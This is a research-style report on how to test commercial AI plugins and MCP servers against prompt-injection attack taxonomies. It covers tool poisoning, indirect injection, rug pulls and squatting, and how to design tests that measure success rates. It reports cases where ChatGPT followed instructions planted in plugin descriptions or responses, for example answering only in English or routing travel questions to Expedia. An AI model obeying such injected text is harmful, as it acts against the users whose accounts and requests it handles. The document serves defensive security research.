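# Testing commercial AI plugins against an attack taxonomy, and the terms of service that restrict it

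## What is a third-party plugin, and how can text turn it into a means of attack?

A third-party plugin is an add-on that lets an AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, use a service that another company runs. A travel plugin lets the assistant look up live fares, and a mail plugin lets it read and send messages. The assistant runs on a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text, and the plugin exchanges text with the model, much of it in ordinary English. This makes plugins easy to write, but it also opens them to an unusual kind of attack, because anyone who can get a sentence into the model's input has some chance of changing what the model does next. Security researchers have classified these attacks in attack taxonomies and would like to try them on plugins that people use. Most of those plugins are commercial products on private servers,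 and their terms of service restrict such testing.

In this report, "plugin" covers ChatGPT plugins, GPT actions, ChatGPT apps, MCP servers, agent skills, and the chatbot add-ons that website owners install. The platform is the company whose assistant hosts the plugin, and the plugin vendor is the outside company that builds and runs it.

### One request, step by step

In June 2023, the travel-search company Kayak had a plugin in ChatGPT's store. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) includes simplified copies of the two files that defined it. The first file, the manifest, contains the plugin's name, its login method, a contact address, a link to legal information and two descriptions of what the plugin does, one for the user and one for the model. The second, the API specification, lists the operations that Kayak's server offers to other programs and the data that each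 operation needs.

1. The user enables the plugin. The platform puts the description meant for the model, along with the list of operations, into the model's context, which is all the text the model has before it when it produces an answer. Kayak's description begins "Search flights, stays & rental cars" and goes on to offer suggestions that fit a budget. At this point the user has not asked for anything.
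2. The user asks for the flight. The model checks the request against the descriptions it has and selects Kayak.
3. The model picks an operation. One of Kayak's carries the summary "Search flights on a flight route for certain dates", which fits.
4. The model fills in the parameters. Among them is the origin of the flight, with a note that the service will approximate it if the request leaves it out. The request may also carry details that the user never typed, such as a country and state.
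5. The platform sends the request to Kayak's server, which runs its own code and returns an answer.
6. The model reads the answer and turns it into a reply.

The platform carries all communication between the user and the vendor, apart from a few exchanges such as logging in to the vendor's service. The model decides whether to call the plugin, which operation to use and what data to send, based largely on prose that the vendor wrote. This is imprecise even when the vendor is honest because, as Iqbal and colleagues point out, a model can interpret a description too broadly or too narrowly. Kayak's descriptions for the user and the model differ by a single full stop, but the format did not require them to match, so a dishonest vendor could describe the plugin one way to the user and another way to the model.

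Newer plugins follow much the same cycle. Most of them use MCP, the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets an assistant discover and call tools on an outside server. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*, divide an MCP interaction into three phases. At registration, the assistant collects each tool's name, natural-language description and list of parameters. At invocation, the model selects a tool and calls it. In the response phase, the server returns a free-form result, typically after reading data from another source. This matters for security because the text returned to the model may have been written by someone unknown to both the user and the vendor.

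Assistants also now have more freedom in what they send to plugins and when. According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, the assistant uses installed plugins automatically when they are relevant to a request, so the user need not name one. The data sent can include information that was not in the request. In an example from OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, a user asks the design service Canva for a business flyer, and Canva may use a detail remembered from an earlier conversation, that the user walks dogs for a living. Settings determine whether a person sees a call before it is sent. They range from asking every time to, for some apps, allowing every action without another confirmation.

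### Forms and numbers

OpenAI brought plugins to ChatGPT in March 2023 and then turned them into GPT actions, a similar mechanism inside the customised versions of ChatGPT that it calls GPTs. Anthropic, a competitor, presented MCP on 25 November 2024 in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) as a single replacement for the custom connection that every new data source had needed. OpenAI used the same standard as the basis for ChatGPT apps, which it launched on 6 October 2025 with partners such as Spotify and Zillow. OpenAI's *Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK* (2025) shows these apps adding maps, playlists and other interactive elements to the chat. Agent skills differ because they need not connect to any outside service; a skill can consist only of written instructions, which the assistant loads when a task calls for them. However, Anthropic's *MCP servers can now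 ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) announced on 24 November 2026 that a server can supply skills together with its tools. OpenAI has also returned to the word "plugin", which in ChatGPT now means a package that can hold apps, skills or both. Its *GPTs in ChatGPT* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard date for retiring custom GPTs in favour of such packages. Blanco (2026), in *Anthropic abre el portal de plugins para Claude*, describes Claude's plugins in nearly the same terms.

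Plugin catalogues have grown quickly. Iqbal and colleagues worked from the 268 plugins in ChatGPT's store on 6 June 2023. In *Confused ChatGPT*, Wang, Jha and Lin (2026) report that the ChatGPT app directory grew from 122 apps in December 2025 to 888 on 4 May 2026, including 32 of OpenAI's own. MCP servers are far more numerous and harder to count. In a September 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues found 18,770 active servers in the official MCP Registry. AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs*, a third-party index that draws mostly on the same registry, listed 78,140 on 5 December 2026. The two counts use different rules and dates, so it is unclear how much of the gap is growth.

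Use has also risen. ChatGPT users triggered 98 times as many MCP tool calls in August 2026 as in January, according to *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) by the Agentic AI Foundation, which now houses the standard. Developers downloaded the MCP software kits more than 700 million times in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from about 90 million in the same month a year earlier, as Soria Parra and Delimarsky report in *Two Years of MCP Builders* (2026).

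The many rarely installed plugins are probably less important to test than their number suggests. Ten listings account for about 64 million of the 99 million package installs that AgentMarketIndex could measure over 30 days. But it could measure installs for fewer than a third of its listings. A server that a company hosts remotely may have no package downloads to count, so this measure may well miss some of the most heavily used commercial plugins.

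### The parties and whom they trust

A plugin request involves five parties. The user installs the plugin, logs in to accounts and types the prompts. The platform reviews and lists plugins and relays the messages. The vendor writes the descriptions and runs the server. The model provider trains the model. For ChatGPT, the platform and the model provider are the same company, but a shop's website chatbot may well run on a model that the chatbot's maker rents from another company. The fifth party is the owners of the outside content that a plugin fetches, such as web pages, reviews, shared documents and incoming emails. These owners may have no contract with any of the other parties and may not know that the plugin exists.

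Researchers disagree about how far to trust these parties, and their assumptions determine which attacks they find. Iqbal and colleagues, who built the first attack taxonomy for plugins, assume no trust between users, plugins and the platform, and allow that an outsider might take over any of the three. Zhang and colleagues assume that the user is honest and that the server is honest but may be careless, and treat only the outside data as hostile. A plugin description written to deceive the model is therefore a central threat under the first set of assumptions but cannot occur under the second.

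### Why the model follows the wrong text

Conventional software can keep commands separate from data. For example, a program can send a database its query and the user's search term as separate items, so the database never runs the search term as a command. Language models have no equivalent mechanism. A model receives the platform's rules, the user's question, the tool descriptions and the plugin's answers as one run of text. Whether it treats a sentence as an instruction or as information depends on its training. Training makes it fairly good at telling the two apart but doesn't guarantee that it will, so it may follow an attacker's instruction even when that instruction conflicts with the application's purpose.

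Hostile text is hard to filter out. Zhang and colleagues observe that it often consists of harmless-looking language that becomes malicious only in the context of a particular task. A sentence urging the reader to book one hotel rather than another is normal in a review, but it might be an attack if it reaches a model that is about to make a booking with someone's money.

Platforms partly address the problem by labelling each piece of text in the context with a message role. According to Wang and colleagues, ChatGPT gives the highest priority to system messages, which carry the platform's instructions and safety rules, then to user messages, and the lowest to tool messages, which carry the output of plugins. Training teaches the model to prefer the higher-ranking text when two instructions conflict, so it should follow the user's request over a conflicting instruction embedded in a plugin's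 output.

An attacker's instruction in a tool message will often lose to a conflicting instruction in a higher-ranked message. But the ranking comes from training, so it lowers the odds of a successful attack without ruling one out. The model also can't simply disregard tool messages, because plugins are called so that their answers can influence what happens next. And a message's role shows what kind of message it is, not who wrote it. All the apps in a ChatGPT conversation share one context with the user, which Wang and colleagues describe as flat and untagged, with no partition between one vendor's text and another's. This sharing is deliberate, and it lets a user find a flight with one app and then ask for the departure to be added to a calendar run by another. It also lets text from a malicious app affect what the model does with a legitimate one, which is why Wang and colleagues call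 the weakness architectural and doubt that a patch can fix it.

The attacker gains the use of somebody else's access. The model can read the user's mailbox or change the user's calendar because the user has connected those accounts. The attacker can do neither, but may be able to write text that gets the model to do it. Computer scientists have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. A prompt-mediated attack places text in the model's context so that the model acts against the user, the platform or another plugin. These attacks differ mainly in how the text gets into the context.

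In **direct prompt injection**, the attacker is a user who sends hostile instructions to the assistant. For example, a visitor to a shop's website might try to make its chatbot reveal the vendor's confidential instructions. The victim is usually the vendor or the platform.

In **indirect prompt injection**, the attacker hides instructions in content that the model will read later, such as a web page, a document or a plugin's answer. The user asks an innocent question and is the likely victim. The attacker needs no account with the platform, and the vendor may have done nothing worse than pass the text along. If Kayak's server had returned hotel reviews, anyone able to post a review could have tried this attack.

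**Tool poisoning** puts the hostile instructions in the plugin's own tool description, so the attacker is the vendor or someone who has gained control of what the vendor publishes. The timing also differs, because in the cycle that Iqbal and colleagues describe, the description enters the context once the user enables the plugin, before any request. It could therefore affect requests unrelated to the plugin.

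Skills raise a similar worry more plainly, because a skill consists of instructions the model is supposed to follow. They also make a platform's review harder to rely on. Iqbal and colleagues report that OpenAI's 2023 rules called for the company to remove any plugin that changed. Skills from an MCP server, by contrast, are meant to change. Anthropic lists it as a convenience that they update with the server and need no separate installation. Unless the platform checks them again, the model may later load text that no reviewer has approved.

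### The tester's position

Suppose a university researcher wants to find out whether a popular travel plugin is vulnerable to these attacks. The researcher has an ordinary ChatGPT account and no connection with the travel company. Typing hostile instructions into the chat sends test traffic through OpenAI's systems to the vendor's server, which customers are using to book trips. According to OpenAI's help page, each app handles the data it receives under its own terms of service and privacy policy, so even one message involves two companies and two sets of terms. To test indirect injection, the researcher must plant text where the plugin will fetch it, and Zhang and colleagues warn that other people's assistants could come across the same text. To test tool poisoning on the real platform, the researcher would have to load a poisoned plugin there, and so become a vendor too. Each of these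 tests uses systems that belong to somebody else, so the researcher usually can't authorize it, and permission from one owner does not obviously cover another owner's systems.

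## What does an attack taxonomy for plugins contain?

An attack taxonomy gives a researcher testing, say, a travel plugin a starting list of attacks to try. It classifies attacks by who attacks whom, the goal and the method. For example, the goal might be control of a user's account, and the method a fake login page. Iqbal and colleagues wrote the first taxonomy for AI plugins in 2023, mainly to help platforms design better defences. Most later ones cover MCP, and they differ more than you would expect from their shared vocabulary.

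### How the first taxonomy came about

Iqbal and colleagues started from attacks that other researchers had found on the web, in phone apps and in smart-home devices, where outside companies also add software to a shared system. They kept the attacks that a plugin, a user or a platform could carry out. For example, the taxonomy includes plugins that change their function after a user has installed them, because a vendor runs its own server and can change what runs there.

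The three authors used attack trees to find attacks that nobody had described yet. An attack tree has the attacker's goal at its root and branches into the ways of reaching it. To take over a user's account through a plugin, an attacker could send the user to a fake login page, misuse access that the user had already granted, or copy a trusted plugin's name and description and wait for the user to log in. The taxonomy includes all three as methods for the same goal. The authors revised the list in meetings over two months.

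They also checked the taxonomy against real plugins. They downloaded the manifests of the 268 plugins in ChatGPT's store on 6 June 2023, requested the API specifications from the plugins' servers and collected the privacy policies. Then they read the manifests and specifications by hand, noting what each plugin offered, whether it needed an account and what data it collected. If a plugin looked capable of one of the attacks, they installed it in ChatGPT and tried the suspicious function. They revised the taxonomy when they found a new kind of attack or learned that one they had imagined was infeasible. The analysis ran until 31 July and included a few plugins from later dates.

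This kept the taxonomy close to what plugins could do, but it also tied it to one platform in one summer.

### Three pairs and sixteen goals

The taxonomy has three parts, one for each pair of parties that might attack each other. The numbers below show how many plugins Iqbal and colleagues found to have the potential for an attack with each goal.

| Pair | Goals and number of plugins |
|---|---|
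| Plugin and user | Manipulate users (37); harvest user data (35); hijack a user's account (27); hijack a user's machine (2); refuse service to users (2); overload the plugin with requests (1); benefit partner plugins (no count) |
| Plugin and platform | Hijack the platform or a session on it (6); hijack requests meant for a plugin (1); pollute the model's training data (1); steal a plugin's data (no count); refuse service to the platform (no count); overload the plugin (no count) |
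| Plugin and plugin | Hijack all requests on a topic (14); hijack another plugin's requests (12); influence requests to another plugin (2) |

The plugins in these counts are not necessarily malicious. The researchers note that the risks may come from bugs, careless practice or the limits of the platform. Sometimes a plugin needs the risky behaviour to do its job. PDF Exporter, for example, had to receive ChatGPT conversations to turn them into PDF files. When the researchers tried it on a chat that contained login credentials, the plugin's server received those too. The plugin's privacy policy stated that it collected no personal information, but the researchers found nothing in the plugin's specification that would prevent it from receiving such information.

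Some of the four goals without a count would be very hard for an outsider with an ordinary ChatGPT account to observe. For example, two vendors might pass user data directly between their servers, or a platform might quietly keep the data that a plugin returns.

### Credentials, sessions and squatting

The most obvious danger involved credentials. Two plugins, AutoInfra1 and ChatSSHPlug, helped software developers manage remote servers. ChatSSHPlug asked users for their passwords or private keys, and AutoInfra1 asked them to authorise its own key on their machine and share the machine's address. Either vendor, or anyone who broke into its systems, could then have logged in and taken over the machine. They didn't need to trick the model, because users handed over access to get the service.

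Session hijacking did depend on the model. The tool description for AMZPRO, a plugin for writing Amazon product descriptions, included an instruction that ChatGPT always reply in English. When the researchers enabled the plugin and asked in Urdu for a description of some shoes, ChatGPT answered in English without calling the plugin, and it kept using English for the rest of the session. The instruction was harmless, but a hostile one could have entered the context in the same way. Plugins could also put instructions to ChatGPT in their responses. OpenAI's rules banned this, but the researchers found several plugins that did it.

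The third danger is squatting, in which a plugin captures requests that the user meant for another service. One way to do this is to copy another plugin. The store listed a plugin called Upskillr twice, with the same code but different developers, and the researchers could not establish whether the apparent copy was malicious. A plugin can also squat on a function or a whole topic. Expedia's plugin description included an instruction for ChatGPT to use it for any travel-related question. With two competing travel plugins also installed, ChatGPT sent such questions to Expedia without asking which plugin the user preferred. In another trial, a user with two shopping plugins, Tira and Jio, asked to shop at Tira, but ChatGPT sent the request to Jio, which also sold Tira's goods.

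The evidence for these risks consists of recorded conversations more than three years old, which show that the behaviour can occur but not how often. Still, cases like Expedia's seem hard to prevent with rules, because vendors have an ordinary commercial motive to write descriptions that win customers, and no clear line separates advertising copy from an instruction to the model.

### Why the researchers stopped short of attacking

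Iqbal and colleagues sent requests through live plugins and studied what those plugins could do if their owners were hostile. They stress that they did not directly mount attacks. They wanted to map a broad range of possible attacks and left it to others to demonstrate particular ones.

They explain their choices in an appendix on ethics. They judged that publishing a taxonomy would do more good than harm, because adversaries might already be developing attacks in secret. They thought testing it on ChatGPT was justified for similar reasons, and the testing improved the taxonomy. They also considered building a potentially malicious plugin and submitting it to OpenAI's store to test the company's review process, but decided against it because they might accidentally have harmed users, even with precautions. The experiment would also have taught them little, since OpenAI was already known to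 have a single reviewer for all published plugins. Their stated reasons do not include terms of service.

The researchers reported their findings to OpenAI before publication. OpenAI thanked them but concluded that the issues posed no security risk to the platform. The researchers replied that users, plugins and the platform were all at risk. OpenAI asked them to report problems with the model itself, such as invented answers and ignored instructions, through a separate channel, and they did. They also informed the plugin vendors, because they believed vendors had a right to know before the public did. At least one vendor had also reported its problem to OpenAI because only OpenAI could fix it, but OpenAI had not done so.

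### What later taxonomies add

A ChatGPT plugin in 2023 was a web service on the vendor's server. An MCP server can run there too, or it can be a program on the user's own computer. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, notes that a local server runs with the user's identity and can access the user's files. It also has to be installed and updated, which gives an attacker more chances to interfere.

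*Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) therefore organises its taxonomy around the life of a server, from creation through deployment and operation to maintenance. Of its sixteen threat scenarios, seven involve malicious developers, two involve outside attackers and four involve malicious users. The other three are security flaws with no particular attacker behind them, such as an old version that still contains a known bug. Users have a much larger part as attackers than in the 2023 taxonomy, where their only goal was to overload a plugin.

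The biggest addition is a clearer account of timing. In a rug pull, a server works as expected until people trust it, then becomes malicious. The 2023 taxonomy listed plugins that change after approval as only one method among many. Hou and colleagues give the rug pull its own entry and note that the attacker prepares it when the server is created, but the harm comes during operation. A server can also become malicious when its vendor is honest. *MCP-38* (2026) describes one scenario in which an attacker takes over a maintainer's account six months after a tool passed review, and another in which an attacker buys a server's expired web address. A test on the day of installation would miss all of these attacks.

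Hou and colleagues also built a malicious server for each risk in an isolated environment. In one demonstration, three tools all added two numbers, but one was described as the best. The model picked it and, when asked why, cited that claim. They call this preference manipulation, and it resembles what Expedia's description did in 2023. The experiments show that the attacks are feasible, but Hou and colleagues left measuring success rates to future work. *Same Name, Different Server*, a September 2026 census of MCP servers, still cites their sixteen scenarios to describe the threats.

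*MCPXKIT* (2025) extends the malicious user's role to attacking the vendor, including by planting data on the server and making the server leak its code.

*MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) defines twenty attack types: eleven on the server's side, four on the side of the host (the assistant's own software) and five on the user's side. It leaves out flaws that are not specific to MCP. Its main refinement is to divide tool poisoning into six types according to what the poisoned description gets the model to do, such as sending a changed value or using a different tool.

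Tool poisoning that diverted the request to another tool succeeded in about 71% of tests across thirteen models, while the other five kinds averaged 19%. The models date from 2025, so these rates are probably out of date, but with a gap that wide, a single figure for "tool poisoning" would depend heavily on which types a tester included.

Attacks on the host's side succeeded most often, at 82% on average, and one type, forging the identity behind a request, succeeded every time with every model. But Zong and colleagues created these cases by modifying the host's software, for instance to rewrite the user's request before the model acted on it. An attacker who can do that has already broken into the assistant, so the high rate is weak evidence of what a hostile plugin could achieve from outside.

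### Fifty-seven threats, with some repeats

*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has the longest list, with 57 threats. It applies STRIDE to each component of an MCP system. STRIDE is a Microsoft method that sorts threats into six kinds: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (being able to deny an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The paper lists 10 threats for the host and client together, 13 for the model, 19 for the server, 10 for the data stores and tools, and 5 for the authorisation server, which issues access tokens.

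Organizing the taxonomy by component makes it harder to overlook the dull parts of a system, such as its logs and login tokens. But the attacks are less varied than the number of entries suggests. Huang and colleagues took many entries from existing lists. Twelve match the client and server threats in *Enterprise-Grade Security for the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), and ten more make up an OWASP list of risks for language-model applications. Tool poisoning has its own entry, and two others, "advanced tool poisoning" and "full schema poisoning", describe closely related attacks.

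Huang and colleagues also scored the threats with DREAD, another Microsoft method, which rates each threat out of 10 for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, then adds up the ratings. Tool poisoning scored 46.5 out of 50, well into the critical range. These scores are judgements, and some are hard to accept. Exposing configuration files that contain access keys scored only 10, with zero for both damage and affected users, although a leaked key can give a stranger access to an account.

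OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its ranked lists of software risks, has published a short list called the *MCP Top 10*. It covers both attacks, such as tool poisoning and command injection, and administrative failings, such as poor handling of access tokens and a lack of audit records. The list is still in beta and pilot testing. Its headings are broad. Tool poisoning, for example, includes rug pulls, schema poisoning and tool shadowing, according to *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026). OWASP published a separate list for AI agents in December 2025. According to Obot's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, that list concerns what an agent does with its autonomy and covers MCP only in part. It may suit someone testing a whole assistant better than someone testing one plugin.

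### Where the lists agree

The table compares the first plugin taxonomy with four MCP lists. A dash means a list has no recognisable entry for the class, though a broad heading might still cover it. The second column shows whether the attack is prompt-mediated.

| Class of attack | Prompt-mediated? | Iqbal and colleagues | Hou and colleagues | Zong and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | OWASP (MCP) |
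|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile instructions in a tool description | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hostile instructions in a plugin's answer or fetched content | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Change after approval (rug pull) | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Under tool poisoning |
| Theft or exposure of credentials | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wording that wins the model's preference | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
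| Look-alike names | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Injected system commands | Sometimes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Platform takes a vendor's data or requests | No | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Escape from a sandbox | No | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| User's request rewritten inside the host | No | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| SQL injection | No | – | – | – | Yes | – |

All five lists include tool poisoning and indirect prompt injection, so a tester who checks for these two is covering attacks that every group of researchers recognises. Only the 2023 taxonomy includes the platform as an attacker. The MCP lists cover attacks on or through the assistant, and none has an entry for an assistant whose owner competes unfairly with the plugins it hosts. Vendors might care a good deal about such competition.

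Taxonomies can use the same name for different attacks. In 2023, credential theft meant a plugin that asked users for their passwords. Hou and colleagues list it under malicious users who misuse a tool, and Huang and colleagues include the interception of credentials during login. Zong and colleagues use "tool shadowing" to mean that one tool's description changes how the model treats another tool, whereas Huang and colleagues use it for a tool that poses as a legitimate one. Two studies could both report that a plugin resists "shadowing" and have tested different things. To turn a class into a test, a tester therefore has to write down the attacker, the goal and the method rather than rely on the label.

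### Prompt-mediated attacks and ordinary flaws

*Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, traces several of these attacks to the language model, whose reasoning an attacker can steer by manipulating meaning. This suggests a rough way to sort the lists, which is to check whether each attack would still work if a conventional program that follows fixed rules replaced the model. An attack that would still work exploits an ordinary software flaw.

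Tool poisoning fails without a model, because a conventional program would ignore the prose in a tool description. Preference manipulation and hostile instructions in a plugin's answer also fail without one. SQL injection, in which an attacker's input slips commands into a database query, works just as well without a model, as do attacks that exploit stolen login tokens, outdated software or a server that fails under too many requests. If an attack is prompt-mediated only when it needs a model, four of the sixteen scenarios of Hou and colleagues clearly qualify: preference manipulation, tool poisoning, cross-server shadowing and indirect prompt injection. About six of the 57 threats of Huang and colleagues also qualify.

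Several classes include both attacks that are prompt-mediated and attacks that are not. A rug pull is prompt-mediated if the vendor changes the tool description to mislead the model, but not if the vendor changes the server's code to copy customers' data. A look-alike name may mislead the person who installs the plugin or the model that later chooses between tools. An attack can also combine the two kinds, as when hostile text causes the model to send a plugin some input that exploits an ordinary bug on the server.

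Ordinary software flaws are common enough to be worth testing for. In July 2026 Padilla tested 414 MCP servers on the public internet and found 68 reportable vulnerabilities. They included SQL injection and path traversal, which lets an attacker access files outside the permitted folder. They also included a flaw that let an attacker override instructions to the model.

The two kinds need different tests. Padilla's tests simulated an outsider who sends requests to a server without going through an assistant. A test for tool poisoning has to include a model, and its result depends on which model and assistant the tester uses. Responsibility for repairs also differs. A vendor can usually fix SQL injection in its own code, but Tira's vendor could not have stopped ChatGPT from sending its customers to Jio.

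## How is a taxonomy turned into tests that give measurable results?

A taxonomy entry such as "hostile instructions in a plugin's answer" covers thousands of possible attacks. Once a tester has settled on the attacker, the goal and the method, the test still needs an exact entry point and a rule for deciding whether the attack worked. Suppose an imaginary travel plugin returns hotel reviews written by the public, and the assistant can also save hotels to the user's shortlist. A finished test might look like this:

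| Part of the test | For the travel plugin |
|---|---|
| Precondition | An outsider can post a review, and the plugin passes its wording to the model |
| Entry point | The text of one review, on a page that the tester controls |
| Type of test text | First a harmless marker, then, in a private copy of the set-up, a request for a harmless action that the user did not ask for |
| Success criterion | The assistant saves a particular hotel that the tester chose in advance |
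| Control run | The same user request and the same review, without the hostile sentence |
| Severity | What an attacker could do through the same weakness with a real user's permissions |
| Stopping rule | Ten runs for each version of the text, and an immediate halt if a run touches anyone else's data |

### Choices that change the result

Zhang and colleagues break the precondition into four questions. Can an outsider control the source? Does the wording stay intact as it passes through the plugin? Can the plugin's output contain an instruction? Does the plugin filter out suspicious text? If the travel plugin returned only star ratings, an attacker could not insert an instruction, so the tester could skip the test.

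Attack texts have to be written for the entry point being tested. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for tool poisoning, took texts that other researchers had written for plugin answers and put them in tool descriptions. Against one model, these borrowed texts succeeded 0.1% of the time, while texts written for tool descriptions succeeded 41.8% of the time. A tester who had tried only the borrowed texts would have thought the model almost immune.

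Small changes to the success criterion can also change the result substantially. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the model carried out the harmful action and also hid it from the user in its reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those met the concealment requirement, so its published success rate is 8.5%. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) counts an attack as successful if the model calls the attacker's tool. Also requiring the call to include all the data the tool needs reduced one difference between two test conditions from 53.3 to 42.6 percentage points, but barely changed several others.

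The control run is needed because the assistant might save the tester's chosen hotel on its merits. *LongPIBench* (2026) reports that a model met the attacker's goal 3% of the time on one task and 7% on another with no attack text present. The control should differ from the attack only in the hostile sentence. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026), a study of models that write code, compared 700 outputs with an insecure instruction and 700 without for each model, but the two groups also had different kinds of coding task. The researchers therefore warn against attributing the whole difference to the instruction.

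Severity is best recorded separately from the success rate. An attack that saves a hotel to a list does little harm, but the same weakness might let an attacker book the hotel. The DREAD scores that Huang and colleagues use already reflect how easy an attack is, so combining them with a measured success rate would count likelihood twice. I would keep only DREAD's ratings for damage and affected users.

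The rule for when to stop testing determines what an attack success rate measures. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested attacks on seven models acting as web-browsing agents, using 1,024 tasks. The original attack texts worked on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the model. When the test allowed up to 64 attempts per task, revising the text along the way and stopping at the first confirmed success, the range rose to between 30.66% and 95.41%. Both sets of figures are called attack success rates, but the higher ones give the share of tasks on which an attack succeeded at least once in up to 64 attempts. Repetition alone can greatly increase this share. A text that works in 2% of runs would succeed at least once in 64 independent runs about 73% of the time. Stopping at the first success can show whether an attack is possible, but to estimate how often it works, the tester has to fix the number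 of runs in advance and complete them all.

### Does the model have to obey?

Researchers and platforms disagree about whether a test should count an attack only when the model acts on it. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty (OpenAI, 2026) accepts reports of third-party prompt injection if the attacker's text can "reliably hijack" a user's agent and the behaviour is reproducible at least 50% of the time. MCPTox also requires the model to act on the attack. Zhang and colleagues count a plugin as vulnerable whether or not a model obeys the injected text, provided that an outsider can control the source, the plugin fetches that source in realistic use, and the content reaches the model in a form that can still work as an instruction.

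The two sides are measuring different parts of the same product:

P(success) = P(text reaches the context) × P(model obeys, given that it does)

Suppose the travel plugin shows only a selection of reviews, so the tester's review reaches the model in 80% of runs (the delivery rate), and the model obeys it in 25% of those runs (the obedience rate). The attack success rate is then 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2.

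Suppose the platform switches to a model that obeys the hostile review in only 5% of the runs where it receives it. The success rate falls to 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, although the plugin's code is the same and still delivers the review in 80% of runs. A later model that was easier to fool would raise the success rate again without any change by the vendor. If the vendor returned only star ratings, the delivery rate would fall to about zero whichever model the platform used. The model also decides whether to call the plugin, so a model update can change the delivery rate too, unless the tester holds the plugin call fixed or counts only the runs in which the same call took place.

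Real obedience rates vary a lot. Dziemian and colleagues put the attack text directly into the model's context, so delivery was certain and success depended on how the model behaved. Their success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition, the attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. This supports Zhang and colleagues' complaint that successful exploitation is an unstable basis for calling a plugin vulnerable.

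The drop probably overstates the improvement, though. Some of the attacks had been selected because they beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, and nobody in the competition had developed any against Gemini 3 Pro. NIST, the US standards institute, describes the same problem with an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The upgraded model resisted earlier attacks much better than its predecessor, but the measured attack success rate rose dramatically once testers wrote attacks specifically for it. After a model update, a tester needs to run new attacks as well as the old ones.

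If delivery alone counts as a flaw, nearly every useful search or mail plugin has one, because these plugins exist to deliver text that outsiders wrote. Some vendors could remove the flaw only by breaking the product. A platform that received hundreds of such reports would also have little idea which to deal with first.

But OpenAI's threshold excludes attacks that matter. The travel plugin's success rate of 20% is well below 50%, yet if 1,000 users' assistants looked up that hotel, the attacker could expect about 200 successes. Dziemian and colleagues note that low success rates are a meaningful risk when agents process thousands of outside texts a day.

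I think a tester should report the delivery and obedience rates separately. The vendor has most control over delivery and the model provider has most control over obedience, so a combined figure makes it hard to tell who should fix what. The two rates also require different test texts. A harmless canary is enough to measure delivery, as in Zhang and colleagues' procedure. Measuring obedience requires an actual instruction, but not necessarily the live plugin.

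### How many plugins and how many runs?

A tester first decides which plugins the results should represent. A random sample from a registry would consist mostly of plugins that few people install, while a sample of the most popular ones would reveal little about the rest. Zhang and colleagues drew 20 servers at random from 86 on a popularity list, then up to ten tools at random from each. They chose open-source servers so that they could check their answers against the code, so their sample may not resemble closed commercial plugins. They could not test some tools ethically or without a paid account, so they did not count a tool as safe just because they had failed to confirm a flaw. Doing so would have made the sample look safer.

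Here is an illustration of how quickly the work grows:

20 plugins × 12 methods × 3 models × 10 runs = 7,200 runs

That sends 360 requests to each vendor but leaves only ten runs for each combination of plugin, method and model. If the true success rate were 26%, all ten runs would fail about 5% of the time, so a result of no successes in ten is consistent with a true rate of up to about 26% (a one-sided 95% bound). With no successes in 60 runs, the bound falls to about 5%. But running every combination 60 times would take 43,200 runs, so it makes more sense to screen with ten runs each and then repeat the combinations that matter most.

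Chance also produces false alarms. If the assistant does what the attacker wants 3% of the time with no attack present, as happened on one LongPIBench task, about 26% of combinations, or roughly 190 of the 720 in this design, would show at least one "success" in ten runs. A single success also doesn't establish a rate. Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks did not always work again on the same model.

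All these calculations treat the runs as independent, but ten runs of the same text on the same plugin and model will tend to agree with one another. If the correlation between them were 0.5, a standard correction would divide the total number of runs by 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, leaving the equivalent of about 1,300 independent runs.

Plugins that share a model add to the problem, because a model that is easy to fool makes all of them look bad. Different models can also have much the same weaknesses. In *BrowseSafe++*, attacks succeeded against the most resistant model, Sonnet 5, on about 314 of the 1,024 tasks, and on 284 of those they also succeeded against the other six models. Testing three models therefore provides less evidence than it would if their weaknesses were unrelated. Calculating the margin of error by resampling whole plugins rather than single runs, much as Abasıkeleş-Turgut and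 Gümüş did with groups of related test texts, is a partial remedy, but it can't make up for having only three models.

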